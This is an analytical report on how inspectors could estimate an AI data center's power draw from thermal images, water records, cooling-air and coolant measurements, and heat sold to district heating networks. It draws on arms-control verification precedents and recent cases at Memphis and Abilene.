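Arms control researchers began studying thermal images because of a proposed treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Inspectors would need to know that old production plants stayed shut, but some states would not want inspectors on site. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, proposed using commercial satellites to check the plants for waste heat.

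Zhang and von Hippel's *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify that Uranium Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plants are Not Operating* (2000) considered reactors and gaseous diffusion plants, which enrich uranium by pumping it as a gas through thousands of porous barriers. Declassified photographs from American Corona spy satellites suggested that a commercial satellite with one-metre pixels could detect vapour above a reactor's large cooling towers. Landsat-5 could detect the warm roofs of diffusion plants. The paper concluded that such images can establish whether a large plant is running if nobody makes a significant effort to conceal it.

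Warm water is easier to find than a plume because it spreads over a larger area. Zhang recounts that Landsat-5 images taken after the 1986 Chernobyl accident showed that warm water had stopped flowing into the plant's cooling pond, which meant all four reactors were off. When the reactors were running, the warm area covered more than 10 square kilometres.

A second case, the Mayak complex in the Urals, is harder to interpret. Bhupendra Jasani and Alan Blackburn found that a plume in a lake there was up to 10 °C warmer than the rest of the water in 1987. In 1993 the plume was larger and up to 15 °C warmer, although Zhang says the last military reactor at Mayak shut down in 1990. Presumably other reactors on the site were still heating the lake. An inspector who relied on the images could have concluded that plutonium production had increased.

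The method did worse at plants closer in size to the 100 MW example site. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, obtained two Landsat images of a 60 MW research reactor at Brookhaven, near New York, one from a day when it was running and one from a day when it was off. The first showed no convincing sign of heat. Zhang also examined a 1989 image of a diffusion plant at Lanzhou, China, that could draw about 86 MW, and found no clear warming of the roof. The image doesn't show whether the plant was off or its heat was below the detection limit.

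### Two images of Portsmouth

Bernstein, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, tested the roof method on the Portsmouth diffusion plant in Ohio. The plant was an easy target because its full power was 2,260 MW according to Zhang, more than 20 times that of the example site, and each of its three process buildings covered 11 to 13 hectares. Even so, each building filled only eight or nine Landsat-5 pixels.

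An archive held about 200 images of the plant from 1988 to 1998. Bernstein rejected those that had more than 20 percent cloud cover, lacked a preview or contained corrupted data. That left 50, or about five a year. He chose two of them, taken in February 1991 and March 1994.

He first worked out how warm the roofs should be. In a steady state with no sun or wind, the heat that comes up through the roof equals the heat that leaves its upper surface:

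K × (T inside − T roof) ÷ thickness = C × (T roof − T air) + ε × σ × (T roof⁴ − T air⁴)

K measures how well the roof conducts heat, and C measures how readily still air removes it. With air at 60 °C under the ceiling, the roof should be 14 °C warmer than the outside air on a 4 °C day and 6 °C warmer on a 35 °C day. Bernstein expected a rise of 10 to 15 °C or more for most of the year and 5 to 6 °C at worst.

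The same equation gives a heat loss through the roof of about 210 watts per square metre on the 4 °C day. Zhang puts the plant's full power at about 6,000 watts per square metre of process building, so less than 4 percent leaves through the roof, only about a third of it as radiation. Cooling water and air vents carry away most of the rest. The roof temperature mainly indicates how warm the air beneath it is, and a diffusion plant has to stay hot at any output because its uranium compound would otherwise condense or freeze.

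The images gave these temperatures, with the rise above the average for the whole scene in brackets:

| | February 16, 1991 | March 12, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | −15 to −7 °C, breeze | 1 to 10 °C, calm |
| Scene average | −7.7 °C | 4.4 °C |
| Building 333 | 4.1 °C (+11.8) | 26.1 °C (+21.7) |
| Building 330 | 3.9 °C (+11.6) | 24.1 °C (+19.7) |
| Building 326 | 3.4 °C (+11.1) | 22.1 °C (+17.7) |

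All three buildings stood out clearly on both days, which is good evidence that the method can recognize a plant in operation. But the plant looked much hotter in 1994, when less of it was running because the operators had shut down 85 to 90 percent of the enrichment stages in building 326. Roof temperature alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that power had risen. Bernstein attributes the cooler roofs of 1991 to colder air and wind. His calculation matches the 1991 temperatures if wind cooled the roofs by about 14 °C, but he chose the wind speed to fit.

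Comparing buildings within one image should remove most of the effect of weather. Building 326 was 0.6 °C cooler than building 333 in 1991 and 4.0 °C cooler in 1994. Bernstein describes this as a shift of about 4 °C, or four standard deviations, but the gap grew by 3.4 °C, or about three standard deviations. Blurring between pixels could account for 2 °C of the 1994 gap. Building 330 was also 2 °C cooler than building 333 that year, and he mentions no large shutdown there. He concludes that the images suggest a shutdown but do not prove one.

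Even if the drop was real, building 326 still showed 82 percent of building 333's temperature rise, or 76 percent after subtracting the 5 °C that Bernstein's calculation assigns to sunlight. An analyst who assumed that the rise was proportional to activity would have concluded that building 326 was running at about three quarters of building 333's level, when most of it was off.

One problem is that neither image shows a building with everything switched off. An empty building in the sun is warmer than the ground around it, so the analyst doesn't know what reading corresponds to zero power. Bernstein recommended calm, clear weather, finer pixels and occasional measurements of the roofs' emissivity, and suggested taking images at night to reduce the effect of the sun. He thought a shift of several degrees between buildings would probably be detectable with those improvements.

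He still did not regard thermal images as a "robust stand-alone monitoring tool", partly because a host could alter roof temperatures. He recommended using them to trigger inspections, prepare inspectors and reduce the number of visits. Five to ten clear images a year seemed enough, since restarting part of a diffusion plant takes months. A computing site can change its load in seconds, so the same number of images would reveal much less about its average power.

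Roofs are also less informative at a computing site. Operators keep the air in a data hall near room temperature whether the servers are busy or idle. With 27 °C inside and 15 °C outside, Bernstein's equation gives a roof temperature rise of about 3 °C, and the rise would be far smaller with better insulation. An inspector has to look at the cooling equipment instead, and that requires images with much smaller pixels.

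### SatVu's view of a bitcoin mine

The British company SatVu sells thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels. Each pixel covers about 12 square metres, so a large chiller spans two or three of them, while one Landsat-5 pixel could hold hundreds of chillers. Bernstein's rough rule was that recognizing an operating plant takes ten pixels. By that rule, a target had to cover 14 hectares to be recognizable in a Landsat-5 image, but has to cover only about 120 square metres, the area of four large chillers, in a SatVu image.

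The European Space Agency reports that SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, launched in June 2023 and stopped serving customers that December. Its camera recorded mid-wave infrared, at shorter wavelengths than Landsat's thermal band. Near room temperature, radiance rises by about 4 percent per degree at 4 micrometres, compared with about 1.5 percent at 11 micrometres, so the same emissivity error causes a smaller temperature error at the shorter wavelength. During the day, however, reflected sunlight adds to the mid-wave signal.

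In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released an image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that shows distinct heat patterns across rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. A satellite can therefore distinguish warm equipment from cool equipment within a computing site, which Landsat-5 could not do.

Most of the rest of SatVu's release is the company's own claim. SatVu says the heat patterns show how energy use shifts over time, but one image can't show a change. It also calls the activity near-real-time, but Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* confirms that the image came from HotSat-1 before its camera failed, so it was about two years old or more. The release doesn't name the mine. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms has a 700 MW mine in Rockdale, but SatVu gives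 no power figure of its own and doesn't compare the image with meter readings.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) goes further and offers investors a way to check whether an operator's claimed capacity is consistent with its thermal activity. It promises oversight around the clock, regardless of weather, but SatVu had no working satellite when it published this, and cloud blocks thermal infrared. Thermal images could plausibly check claimed capacity in the simple case where a supposedly finished building is cold. A finer check would need a published error figure, which SatVu hasn't given in any of these announcements.

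SatVu has a satellite again, HotSat-2, which the World Meteorological Organization lists as launched on March 30, 2026. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported the start of commercial service in June. The first images, in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), show two refineries and a gas plant rather than computing sites. HotSat-2 imaged one of the refineries, in Cuba, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude.

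HotSat-2's orbit crosses the equator at noon local time, so it passes over most places near noon and midnight. The midnight images should be much better for comparing loads because the sun has been down for hours. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports SatVu's statement that a future constellation could revisit a site up to 20 times a day. More frequent images would help an inspector more than sharper ones because they could show whether equipment stays warm all day or only at certain hours.

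### Drones over Abilene

A drone can get close enough to show individual cooling units in detail. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine when a data center is operating and to identify its cooling and power equipment. It calculates megawatts from equipment and chip counts, not from the temperatures.

SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research*, a December 2025 report from a company that sells energy data, describes thermal images from a flight over OpenAI's site in Abilene. All the heat exchangers at the first two buildings were warm, while workers were still installing those for the next two. SynMax lists each building at 120 MW, a figure from sources other than the images, and expected the next two to have power by mid-2026. These details fit fairly well with the 200 MW that Oracle's post implied in April 2026, and much better than with the 600 MW that Epoch AI expected.

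An observer can't identify a chip or a program from its heat, so SynMax overstates its case when it calls the warm exchangers "definitive evidence of live AI workloads" on a particular Nvidia chip. The heat doesn't prove that anyone is computing, because builders often test cooling systems with electric heaters. SynMax itself expects the first warmth at the next two buildings to come from tests.

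The report is also unclear about which cooling equipment the site uses. It calls the units dry coolers but quotes the developer, Crusoe, as saying that air-cooled chillers reject the heat. A chiller's compressor raises the temperature of its outdoor coil, so anyone trying to convert the images to megawatts would need to know whether the units are chillers or dry coolers.

Thermal images are more useful when combined with an equipment count, because cold units lower the upper limit on the site's power. Suppose the example site has 70 chillers, each able to reject 1.65 MW, and only 35 are warm. The site is then rejecting at most about 58 MW under rated conditions, and a claim that it is drawing 100 MW looks doubtful. If all 70 are warm, the limit is about 116 MW, but the site could be rejecting far less because operators often spread a small load over many machines.

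### Counting hot turbines in Memphis

Thermal images have had their clearest success at a computing site in counting running generators. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal group that opposes xAI's turbines, describes the case in *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. Aerial photographs taken in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the first Colossus site. Days later, the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that only 15 were running.

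SELC then commissioned a thermal flight, and on April 24 it reported that the images showed more than 30 turbines in operation. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025) gives the number as 33 of 35, but more cautiously reports that the turbines were emitting heat, which suggested they were in operation. That caution is reasonable because a turbine stays warm for a while after it stops, but it seems unlikely that 18 turbines had all just shut down when the aircraft passed.

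This worked because a running turbine is so hot that the usual errors hardly matter. Metal at 400 °C radiates about 28 times as much per square metre as the same metal at 20 °C, so the analyst only has to count the hot turbines. The count was enough to contradict a claim that 15 were running, but it doesn't give the site's power, because a hot turbine could be at full output or well below it.

Journalists later used the same method across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI built a gas plant to power Colossus 2. SELC says neighbours' noise complaints in November 2025 were the first public sign of unpermitted turbines there. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* reports that its thermal drone footage showed the turbines running in late January 2026, nearly two weeks after a federal ruling reiterated that they needed a permit.

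Finding undeclared generators may be an inspector's best use of a thermal camera. The example site's undeclared 20 MW turbine would be hard to detect from a 2 °C change at the chillers, but the turbine itself would give off about 30 MW of waste heat if it were 40 percent efficient, much of it through a very hot exhaust. A thermal image could therefore reveal the source of the extra electricity even if it couldn't measure the extra load. It wouldn't help if the power came through an unmetered cable.

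### The missing calibration

To estimate a computing site's power in megawatts from thermal images, someone would have to compare the images with the site's metered load at different power levels and in different weather. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, so there is no error figure for the method at a whole site.

The closest work is on circuit boards. In *Component-wise Power Estimation of Electrical Devices Using Thermal Imaging*, Herglotz, Grosche and colleagues (2023) estimated the power of individual components on a board from images taken with a cheap infrared camera. The mean error was about 10 percent for components that dissipated more than 0.3 watts. Their method needs an outline of each component in the image, but no coating to even out the emissivity.

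An error of 10 percent at the example site would be 10 MW, small enough to give some warning of an extra 20 MW, but there is little reason to expect that accuracy from images of a whole site. The hot surfaces there are farther from the source of the heat than on a board like this, and an analyst would have to estimate the wind and the speed of hundreds of fans.

A bitcoin mine would suit a larger test because its operator can switch machines off at short notice without losing much work. A drone could photograph the cooling equipment at night with the mine at zero, half and full load, while the operator recorded the meter and the fan speeds. The zero-load images would supply the baseline that Bernstein lacked at Portsmouth. Repeating the flights without the fan speeds would show how much accuracy an outside inspector loses.

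## What is lost when a site is cooled without evaporating water?

If a site evaporates no water, an inspector can learn almost nothing about its power from the water bill. The site still gives off the same heat, though, and the inspector can usually measure it in the coolant loop. Buildings that cool their servers with outside air are the hardest cases, because they may have no coolant loop to measure.

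### Dry coolers, chillers and hybrids

A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Fans blow outdoor air across a coil, and the liquid inside always stays somewhat warmer than that air. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, uses a rule of thumb of 5 °C for this difference. By that rule, a site that needs liquid at 45 °C can rely on dry coolers until the outdoor air reaches 40 °C.

An air-cooled chiller also releases its heat through a coil and fans, but its compressor lets it supply water colder than the outdoor air. Oracle (2026) compares the idea to home air conditioning, in which a sealed circuit reuses the same fluid.

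Hybrid systems run dry in cool weather and evaporate water in hot weather. Some spray water over the coil, so that evaporation removes most of the heat. Others use adiabatic cooling, wetting the incoming air to cool it before it reaches the coil or the servers. Either kind can have a sealed coolant loop, and Masanet warns that a "closed-loop" system may still use water.

Some data centers cool their servers just by blowing outside air past them. Amazon does this about 90 percent of the time and wets the air only when the outdoor temperature exceeds roughly 85 °F (29 °C).

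### A nearly empty water record

OpenAI's site in Abilene uses air-cooled chillers. According to Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025), each of the eight buildings needs a million US gallons to fill its loop, then about 50,000 gallons a year for maintenance. Maintenance for the whole site therefore takes about 4 cubic metres a day. An inspector who put that figure into the evaporation formula would infer a power of 0.14 MW, while Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW per building implies about 1,200 MW for the site.

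The first fill of the cooling loop would stand out on a water bill and could help an inspector work out when a building was nearly ready. The volume of water is a poor guide to the load, though. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a site with 100 MW of IT power takes 0.5 to 1.5 million litres, but each Abilene building, with about the same IT power, takes 3.8 million.

The same problem appears across a county. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that data centers served by Loudoun Water in Virginia withdrew 10.9 million gallons on their peak day in 2024, with an IT load of about 4,000 MW. If three quarters of the water evaporated, as Han and colleagues usually assume, the formula gives about 1,000 MW. It would miss three quarters of the load even on the day of heaviest water use, because many of these sites rely mainly on dry cooling.

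Changes in water use are just as unreliable. Amazon compared two identical data centers on one campus and found that the one running at higher temperatures used about half as much water. Amazon's water use in Northern Virginia fell by 42 percent in a year while demand for computing grew. An inspector using water to estimate power would have concluded that the load had fallen.

Zhang and colleagues simulated how water use changes with the outdoor temperature at which evaporative cooling starts. The last column shows their median results across many climates and coolant temperatures, applied to the example site's 87 MW of IT power.

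| Evaporation starts at | Median WUE (litres per kWh) | Average water use at the example site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 1.214 | 2,500 m³ a day |
| 10 °C | 0.820 | 1,700 m³ a day |
| 20 °C | 0.369 | 770 m³ a day |
| 30 °C | 0.026 | 54 m³ a day |
| 40 °C | 0.000 | Almost none |

Raising the setting from 20 to 30 °C removes 93 percent of the water use without any change in the computing load.

### Measuring the heat in the air

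Without evaporation, the heat leaves in warm air, which obeys the same kind of balance as coolant in a pipe:

heat carried = volume of air per second × density × specific heat × temperature rise

A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms at 20 °C, and warming a kilogram by one degree takes about 1,005 joules. If the air warms by 15 °C, removing 1 MW therefore takes:

1,000,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1,005 × 15) ≈ 55 cubic metres a second

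Water warming by the same amount would need to flow at only 16 litres a second. The whole example site would have to move 5,500 cubic metres of air a second.

The cooling air leaves through many openings, whereas a pipe carries its water through one known cross-section. Epoch AI counts 24 fans on each chiller at Abilene. If the example site's 58 chillers were similar, the site would have 1,392 fan outlets, and an inspector could realistically measure only a sample.

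Air also flows unevenly through each unit. Suppose air passes through half of a coil at 2 metres a second and warms by 20 °C, and through the other half at 4 metres a second and warms by 10 °C. Both halves carry the same heat. An inspector who multiplied the average speed (3 metres a second) by the average rise (15 °C) would overestimate the total heat by 12.5 percent. To avoid this, the inspector has to measure speed and temperature together at many points.

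Recirculation causes another error. If a cooler warms air by 15 °C and 10 percent of the air entering it is its own exhaust, the intake is about 1.7 °C warmer than the surrounding air. An inspector who used a weather station's reading as the intake temperature would calculate a rise of 16.7 °C and overestimate the heat by 11 percent. Recirculation changes with the wind, which can also speed up or slow down the flow through the fans.

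Air density also matters, since air at 35 °C weighs 5 percent less per cubic metre than air at 20 °C. Together, these errors could plausibly reach 10 or 20 percent, enough to hide the undeclared 20 MW turbine from the earlier example.

### What remains in the pipe

At most large AI sites, the heat passes through liquid before it reaches the air. The pipe to a dry cooler carries all the heat that the cooler rejects, so an inspector can measure that heat at the pipe as accurately as at a site with cooling towers.

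Air-cooled chillers are slightly harder to check because the compressors' heat goes straight to the outdoor coil without passing through the water pipe. The inspector has to add the compressors' electricity to the heat measured in the pipe.

This arrangement also rules out the test that Singapore requires, because an air-cooled chiller has no water pipe on its warm side. That test compares the heat on a chiller's cold and warm sides. An inspector would need another way to check the meters, such as adding a heater of known power to the loop.

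Buildings that blow outside air past the servers may have no liquid to measure. Amazon's standard buildings are especially hard to check because they also have no obvious outdoor fans to count. An inspector there would have to measure the air or rely on evidence from outside the cooling system.

### A site that evaporates water for a tenth of the year

Suppose the example site draws a steady 100 MW and uses dry cooling for nine tenths of the year. For the other 876 hours, it sprays its coils, and evaporation removes all the heat at 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. The site then evaporates:

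100,000 kW × 876 hours × 1.5 litres ≈ 131 million litres a year

That is 131,000 cubic metres, or an average of 360 a day. What an inspector can infer depends on how much else is known:

| What the inspector has | Inferred power |
|---|---|
| Annual total, wrongly assuming year-round cooling towers | 12 MW |
| Annual total, assuming evaporation for 5 to 15 percent of the year | 67 to 200 MW |
| Annual total and a log showing 876 hours of evaporation | 100 MW, averaged over those hours |
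| A reading of 150 m³ evaporated in one hot hour | 100 MW during that hour |

Han and colleagues say evaporative assistance typically operates 5 to 15 percent of the time. The calculation uses evaporated water, so the inspector must first subtract any blowdown.

Hourly readings are much better than daily ones, because daily evaporation also depends on how long the system sprays. At the same load, it evaporates 1,500 cubic metres if it sprays for ten hours on a hot day and 3,600 if it sprays all day. In an hour of continuous spraying, the undeclared turbine's 20 MW would raise evaporation from 150 to 180 cubic metres, which a decent meter could detect.

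But a hot-day reading gives the power only on hot days. An extra 20 MW load running for the other 7,884 hours of the year would use about 158,000 MWh without adding anything to the water record. To find that load, the inspector would have to measure the coolant in cooler weather.

The calculation is less reliable when the system wets the incoming air. Evaporation then depends on how much air the fans move and how far the water cools it:

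litres per kWh of heat = 1.48 × cooling of the incoming air ÷ temperature rise through the equipment

If water cools the incoming air by 5 °C and the equipment then warms it by 15 °C, the system evaporates about 0.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. If the fans speed up and the air warms by only 10 °C, the system evaporates 0.74 litres per kilowatt-hour, about 50% more for the same load.

Daily records can at least help identify the type of cooling. Han and colleagues compare peak-day water use with the daily average. The ratio is about 2 to 2.5 for cooling towers, around 6.5 for an Iowa campus that uses evaporative assistance, and more than 30 in the plans for a site in Wisconsin. The hybrid in this example has a ratio of 10 if it sprays throughout its hottest day. An inspector who saw that ratio would know not to use the formula for year-round towers.

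Adding a hybrid system to an existing site can also look like a drop in load. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) describes a 24-month trial by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The trial cut a data center's WUE from 1.27 to 0.70 litres per kilowatt-hour without worsening its energy performance. An inspector who estimated the load from water use and the old WUE, unaware of the new cooler, would have underestimated it by 45 percent.

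### How much extra electricity does dry cooling use?

Companies often put the extra electricity needed to avoid evaporation at 25 to 35 percent, but they don't always say what it is a percentage of. Amazon says that chillers typically need that much more electricity. Amazon's *Just back from WEFTEC* says that evaporation reduces "operational energy use" by 25 to 35 percent during summer peaks, while *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* applies the same range to peak cooling power. For the example site, the extra power could be 25 to 35 MW if the percentage applies to the whole facility, but only about 3 MW if it applies to 10 MW of cooling.

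Han and colleagues compare annual figures for two Nevada data centers run by the same company and find that the one with little evaporative cooling had a PUE 6.4 to 10.2 percent higher. The same increase at the example site would raise facility power from 100 MW to between 106 and 110 MW with no new servers. If the operator switched to dry cooling and forgot to update its declaration, an inspector would find 6 to 10 MW more than declared, none of it used for computing.

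The gap can be much larger on hot days. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) cites a company's figures for Central Europe, where evaporation lowers peak PUE from 1.35 to 1.10. With 87 MW of IT power, this would reduce facility power from 117 to 96 MW. The difference is about equal to the undeclared turbine's output, so an inspector has to compare heat and declared power for the same hours and know which cooling mode was running.

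Zhang and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion. In their simulations, dry cooling had a lower PUE than evaporative cooling in about 76 percent of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature, with a median of 1.075 compared with 1.083. This is partly because they assumed the evaporative system's spray pumps ran continuously. They also included coolant as warm as 50 °C, which a dry cooler can supply without a chiller in almost any weather. Most of the extra power needed to avoid evaporation seems to go to running compressors, so a site with warm coolant may need very little of it.

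### Can fan or compressor power reveal the heat load?

Fans and compressors use more electricity when they have more heat to remove, so a meter on the cooling plant provides another clue to how much power the servers are using. It could help even if an undeclared turbine supplied some of the servers.

Fan power is sensitive to load because it rises with roughly the cube of fan speed. If the load grows by 20 percent and everything else stays the same, the fans have to move about 20 percent more air, which takes 73 percent more power. But a rise in outdoor temperature from 20 to 25 °C also requires about 20 percent more air when liquid enters the dry cooler at 50 °C, so an inspector needs to know the air and liquid temperatures too. Even then, the inspector learns little from fan power if the fans are already at their minimum or maximum speed.

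Compressor power has a similar weakness. The chiller in Ko and colleagues' model moves 5.5 units of heat per unit of electricity at its rated conditions, so 15 MW of compressor power would imply 83 MW of heat. If hot weather reduced the ratio to 4, the same 15 MW would imply 60 MW. When the weather is cold enough for free cooling, the compressors may use no power while the servers run at full load.

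These readings are better for spotting changes than for estimating megawatts. If fan or compressor power rises sharply between two days with the same outdoor and coolant temperatures, the inspector has a good reason to ask why. The cause could be a new load, but dirty coils would have much the same effect.

### How far the industry has moved

Microsoft's *Sustainable by design* (2024) says all its new data center designs since August 2024 use no water for cooling. Microsoft planned pilots in Phoenix, Arizona, and Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, for 2026, and expected sites with the new design to begin opening in late 2027. The company says the change will raise PUE but increase annual energy use only slightly, because the new chips can use warmer coolant.

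Microsoft also says the design saves more than 125 million litres of water a year per data center, based on a fleet average of 0.30 litres per kilowatt-hour. Together, these figures imply an average IT load of about 48 MW. The same calculation will not work for the new buildings, because both figures will be close to zero.

The company's existing sites vary widely. Priest and Solomon, in *Inside Microsoft’s two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth*, give these ranges:

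| Type of cooling | Annual water use per Microsoft data center |
|---|---|
| Cooling towers | 750–1,150 million litres |
| Hybrid coolers | 350–425 million litres |
| Outside air, wetted on hot days | 0–300 million litres |
| Air-cooled chillers | None for cooling |
| Liquid-cooled AI design | None for cooling |

About 90 percent of Microsoft's owned fleet in 2025 reportedly used little or no water for cooling. That figure includes buildings that evaporate water to cool their air on hot days, so the share that evaporates no water is smaller.

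Several of the largest AI sites already reject their heat without evaporating water. Colossus 2 uses air-cooled chillers and dry coolers. Abilene, which Epoch AI lists as operational with an estimated 824 MW of IT power, also uses chillers. Crusoe says it chose them for Abilene despite their higher lifetime and maintenance costs, and it describes non-evaporative cooling as its general approach.

Other sites use water only on the hottest days. Han and colleagues describe a planned 1 GW data center in Boone County, Indiana, that will use no water for most of the year but has a reservation of 8 million gallons a day. They estimate that 100 MW of IT power needs a reservation of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day, depending on the cooling. An inspector who knew only the reservation could therefore infer an IT power anywhere from 320 to 1,600 MW.

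Amazon reports a WUE of 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour for 2025. It needs water for cooling only 3 percent of the year in Ohio, and has chosen not to use evaporative cooling in Cape Town or Querétaro, Mexico. Dividing its 2.5 billion gallons by its WUE gives about 79 TWh of IT energy, assuming both figures cover the same sites. Google's ratio of water to electricity gave only 10 TWh for the same volume.

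The move away from evaporation may not be complete. Axios' *Amazon touts water savings amid data center pushback* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google argue that using water can be the most efficient option on the hottest days.

Warmer coolant weakens that argument. Nvidia's next systems will accept coolant at 45 °C, and Zhang and colleagues find that dry coolers could supply this for at least 99.5 percent of the year across 77 percent of the world's land. To reach the same level in every climate zone, dry coolers would need a coolant temperature of 49 °C, while evaporative systems need only 33 °C.

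Running that warm makes chips leak more current and draw more power. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations of evaporative cooling, total energy use was lowest with coolant at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco. The extra electricity also becomes heat, so the heat balance still holds, but a facility's PUE can fall while its total power draw rises.

The shift to liquid cooling partly makes up for the water record an inspector loses, because it puts more of the heat into pipes. But Han and colleagues say that air still cools at least about 20 percent of the load in liquid-cooled AI racks.

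### Rivers, lakes and the sea

Some sites pass their heat to a body of water. Masanet's examples include seawater-cooled data centers on land, floating data centers and underwater ones. These sites use once-through cooling, so they consume almost no water, however much power they use.

The heat is still fairly easy to measure if the water enters and leaves through pipes. The inspector should measure the incoming and outgoing temperatures in the site's own pipes, because tides and currents can change the temperature of the open water by more than the site does. If an underwater data center releases its heat through its walls, it has no discharge pipe, and the inspector would have to measure the coolant inside.

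## Does selling waste heat weaken the check or strengthen it?

Some sites sell part of their heat to a district heating network. This makes water bills and thermal images less useful, because less heat reaches the site's own coolers. But an inspector who has readings for both the sold heat and the rest can get a better estimate than if the site sold no heat.

### From the server to the radiator

Meta's data center in Odense, Denmark, supplies heat to the local utility, Fjernvarme Fyn. According to Ramboll's *Largest Danish heat pump installation utilizing surplus heat from data center*, heat exchangers in the data center warm a water circuit that runs to a plant next door. Heat pumps there raise the temperature to 70–75 °C, and other pumps send the heat into the city's network. UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *Fjernvarme Fyn utilization of surplus heat from data centers* gives the starting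 temperature of the server heat as 27 °C and the temperature of the network's return water as 40 °C.

Most district heating networks run too hot to take server heat directly. *Towards a Systematic Survey for Carbon Neutral Data Centers* (2021) gives typical temperatures of 90 °C for the supply and 70 °C for the return. German networks usually run close to 100 °C, according to *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024). A site with hot-water cooling could still heat suitable buildings without a heat pump.

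Customers need little heat in summer, but the servers keep producing it, so the site also needs backup coolers. *Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* (2026) splits the recovered heat at each moment into three parts:

recovered heat = heat to the network + heat to a power-generating unit + heat rejected

Few sites have the power-generating unit, so the heating network and the coolers normally remove all the heat between them. If the network takes almost nothing in July, the coolers have to be big enough for nearly the whole load. Selling heat therefore hardly changes what an inspector learns from counting coolers in a satellite image.

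### A site that sells 40 MW in winter

Suppose the example site draws a steady 100 MW and sells 40 MW of heat in winter and 5 MW in summer, with no heat pump. The inspector measures the heat flowing through the pipe to the coolers and the pipe to the heat network, each to within 2 percent and with independent errors.

| | Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Heat sold | 40 MW | 5 MW |
| Heat rejected by the site's coolers | 60 MW | 95 MW |
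| Error if the inspector ignores the sale | 40 MW too low | 5 MW too low |
| Error if the inspector meters both pipes | ±1.4 MW | ±1.9 MW |
| Error if the inspector meters the sale but estimates the rest from water records (±12%) | ±7 MW | ±11 MW |

An inspector who ignored the heat sale in winter would miss 40 MW of heat, twice the amount needed to hide the undeclared 20 MW turbine from the earlier example. With both pipes metered, the error is slightly smaller than the 2 MW it would be without a sale. The sale reduces the error more if the inspector has to use water records for the coolers, because 40 MW of the heat is then measured with a meter instead of estimated from those less accurate records.

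The large difference between the network's supply and return temperatures also makes the heat measurement more accurate. If water leaves at 70 °C and returns at 40 °C, an error of 0.1 °C in the difference changes the measured heat by only 0.3 percent, compared with 1 percent in a coolant loop that warms by 10 °C.

### How much is the buyer's meter worth?

A buyer who pays for heat has a reason to check the meter. In Stockholm's heat market, suppliers receive about €190,000 a year for each megawatt delivered, according to Covenant of Mayors (2023). If winter and summer each last six months, the example site sells 22.5 MW on average, worth about €4.3 million a year at that price. A 2 percent meter error would cost the buyer or the seller about €86,000 a year.

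The buyer's interest doesn't fully match the inspector's. An operator with an undeclared load would want the heat meter to read low, and a low reading also saves the buyer money. The buyer might still notice, because the heat entering the network should equal the heat delivered to customers plus pipe losses and any change in stored heat. But if the pipe losses are uncertain, this comparison would reveal only a large error.

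The buyer's incentive also depends on the contract. heise online's *Google finds customers for waste heat from a data center* reports that the town of Hamina, Finland, was to receive Google's heat for free, so a wrong reading would not directly cost either side money.

By itself, even a perfect meter on the sold heat gives only a lower limit on the site's total power. If the undeclared turbine starts up while the network is already taking all the heat it can use, the coolers reject 80 MW instead of 60, but the buyer's record still shows sales of 40 MW.

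### Who pays for the heat pump's electricity?

A heat pump's electricity ends up as heat in the network's water, along with the heat from the servers. Engineers describe the pump's efficiency by its coefficient of performance (COP), the heat it delivers divided by the electricity it uses. Ignoring small losses:

heat from the site = heat delivered × (1 − 1 ÷ COP)

To deliver 40 MW of heat, a heat pump with a COP of 4 at the example site would use 10 MW of electricity and take 30 MW of heat from the site. If everything else still drew 100 MW, the coolers would reject the other 70 MW. The inspector would add the delivered heat to the rejected heat and get 110 MW.

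| Who owns the pump | Facility power | Delivered plus rejected heat | Pump electricity to subtract | Inferred facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | 110 MW | 110 MW | None | 110 MW |
| The network | 100 MW | 110 MW | 10 MW | 100 MW |

If the operator owns the pump, the pump's electricity is part of facility power. The inspector then subtracts the 10 MW only when they need the power of everything else, for example because the declared figure leaves out the pump. If the network owns the pump, the inspector must always subtract its electricity, or an honest site will appear to have a 10 MW undeclared load. Subtracting it when the operator owns the pump and has declared its electricity would hide 10 MW of undeclared load.

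The pump's electricity meter gives the best correction. Assuming a COP is less reliable because the COP changes with the temperatures on both sides of the pump. If the true COP were 3.5, the site would be supplying 28.6 MW instead of 30. When the network owns the pump, the inspector can avoid the correction by measuring the water between the site and the pump, though thermometer errors matter more there because the temperature difference is smaller.

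Design figures are a poor substitute for readings. PlanEnergi's *Projektforslag for udnyttelse af overskudsvarme fra datacenter* (2026) proposes a heat pump at a data center that TDC operates in Albertslund, near Copenhagen. TDC would own the heat pump, which would turn 400–600 kW of waste heat into about 700 kW for the heat network. Those figures allow a coefficient of performance from 2.3 to 7, so the servers' heat can't be calculated from the 700 kW output alone.

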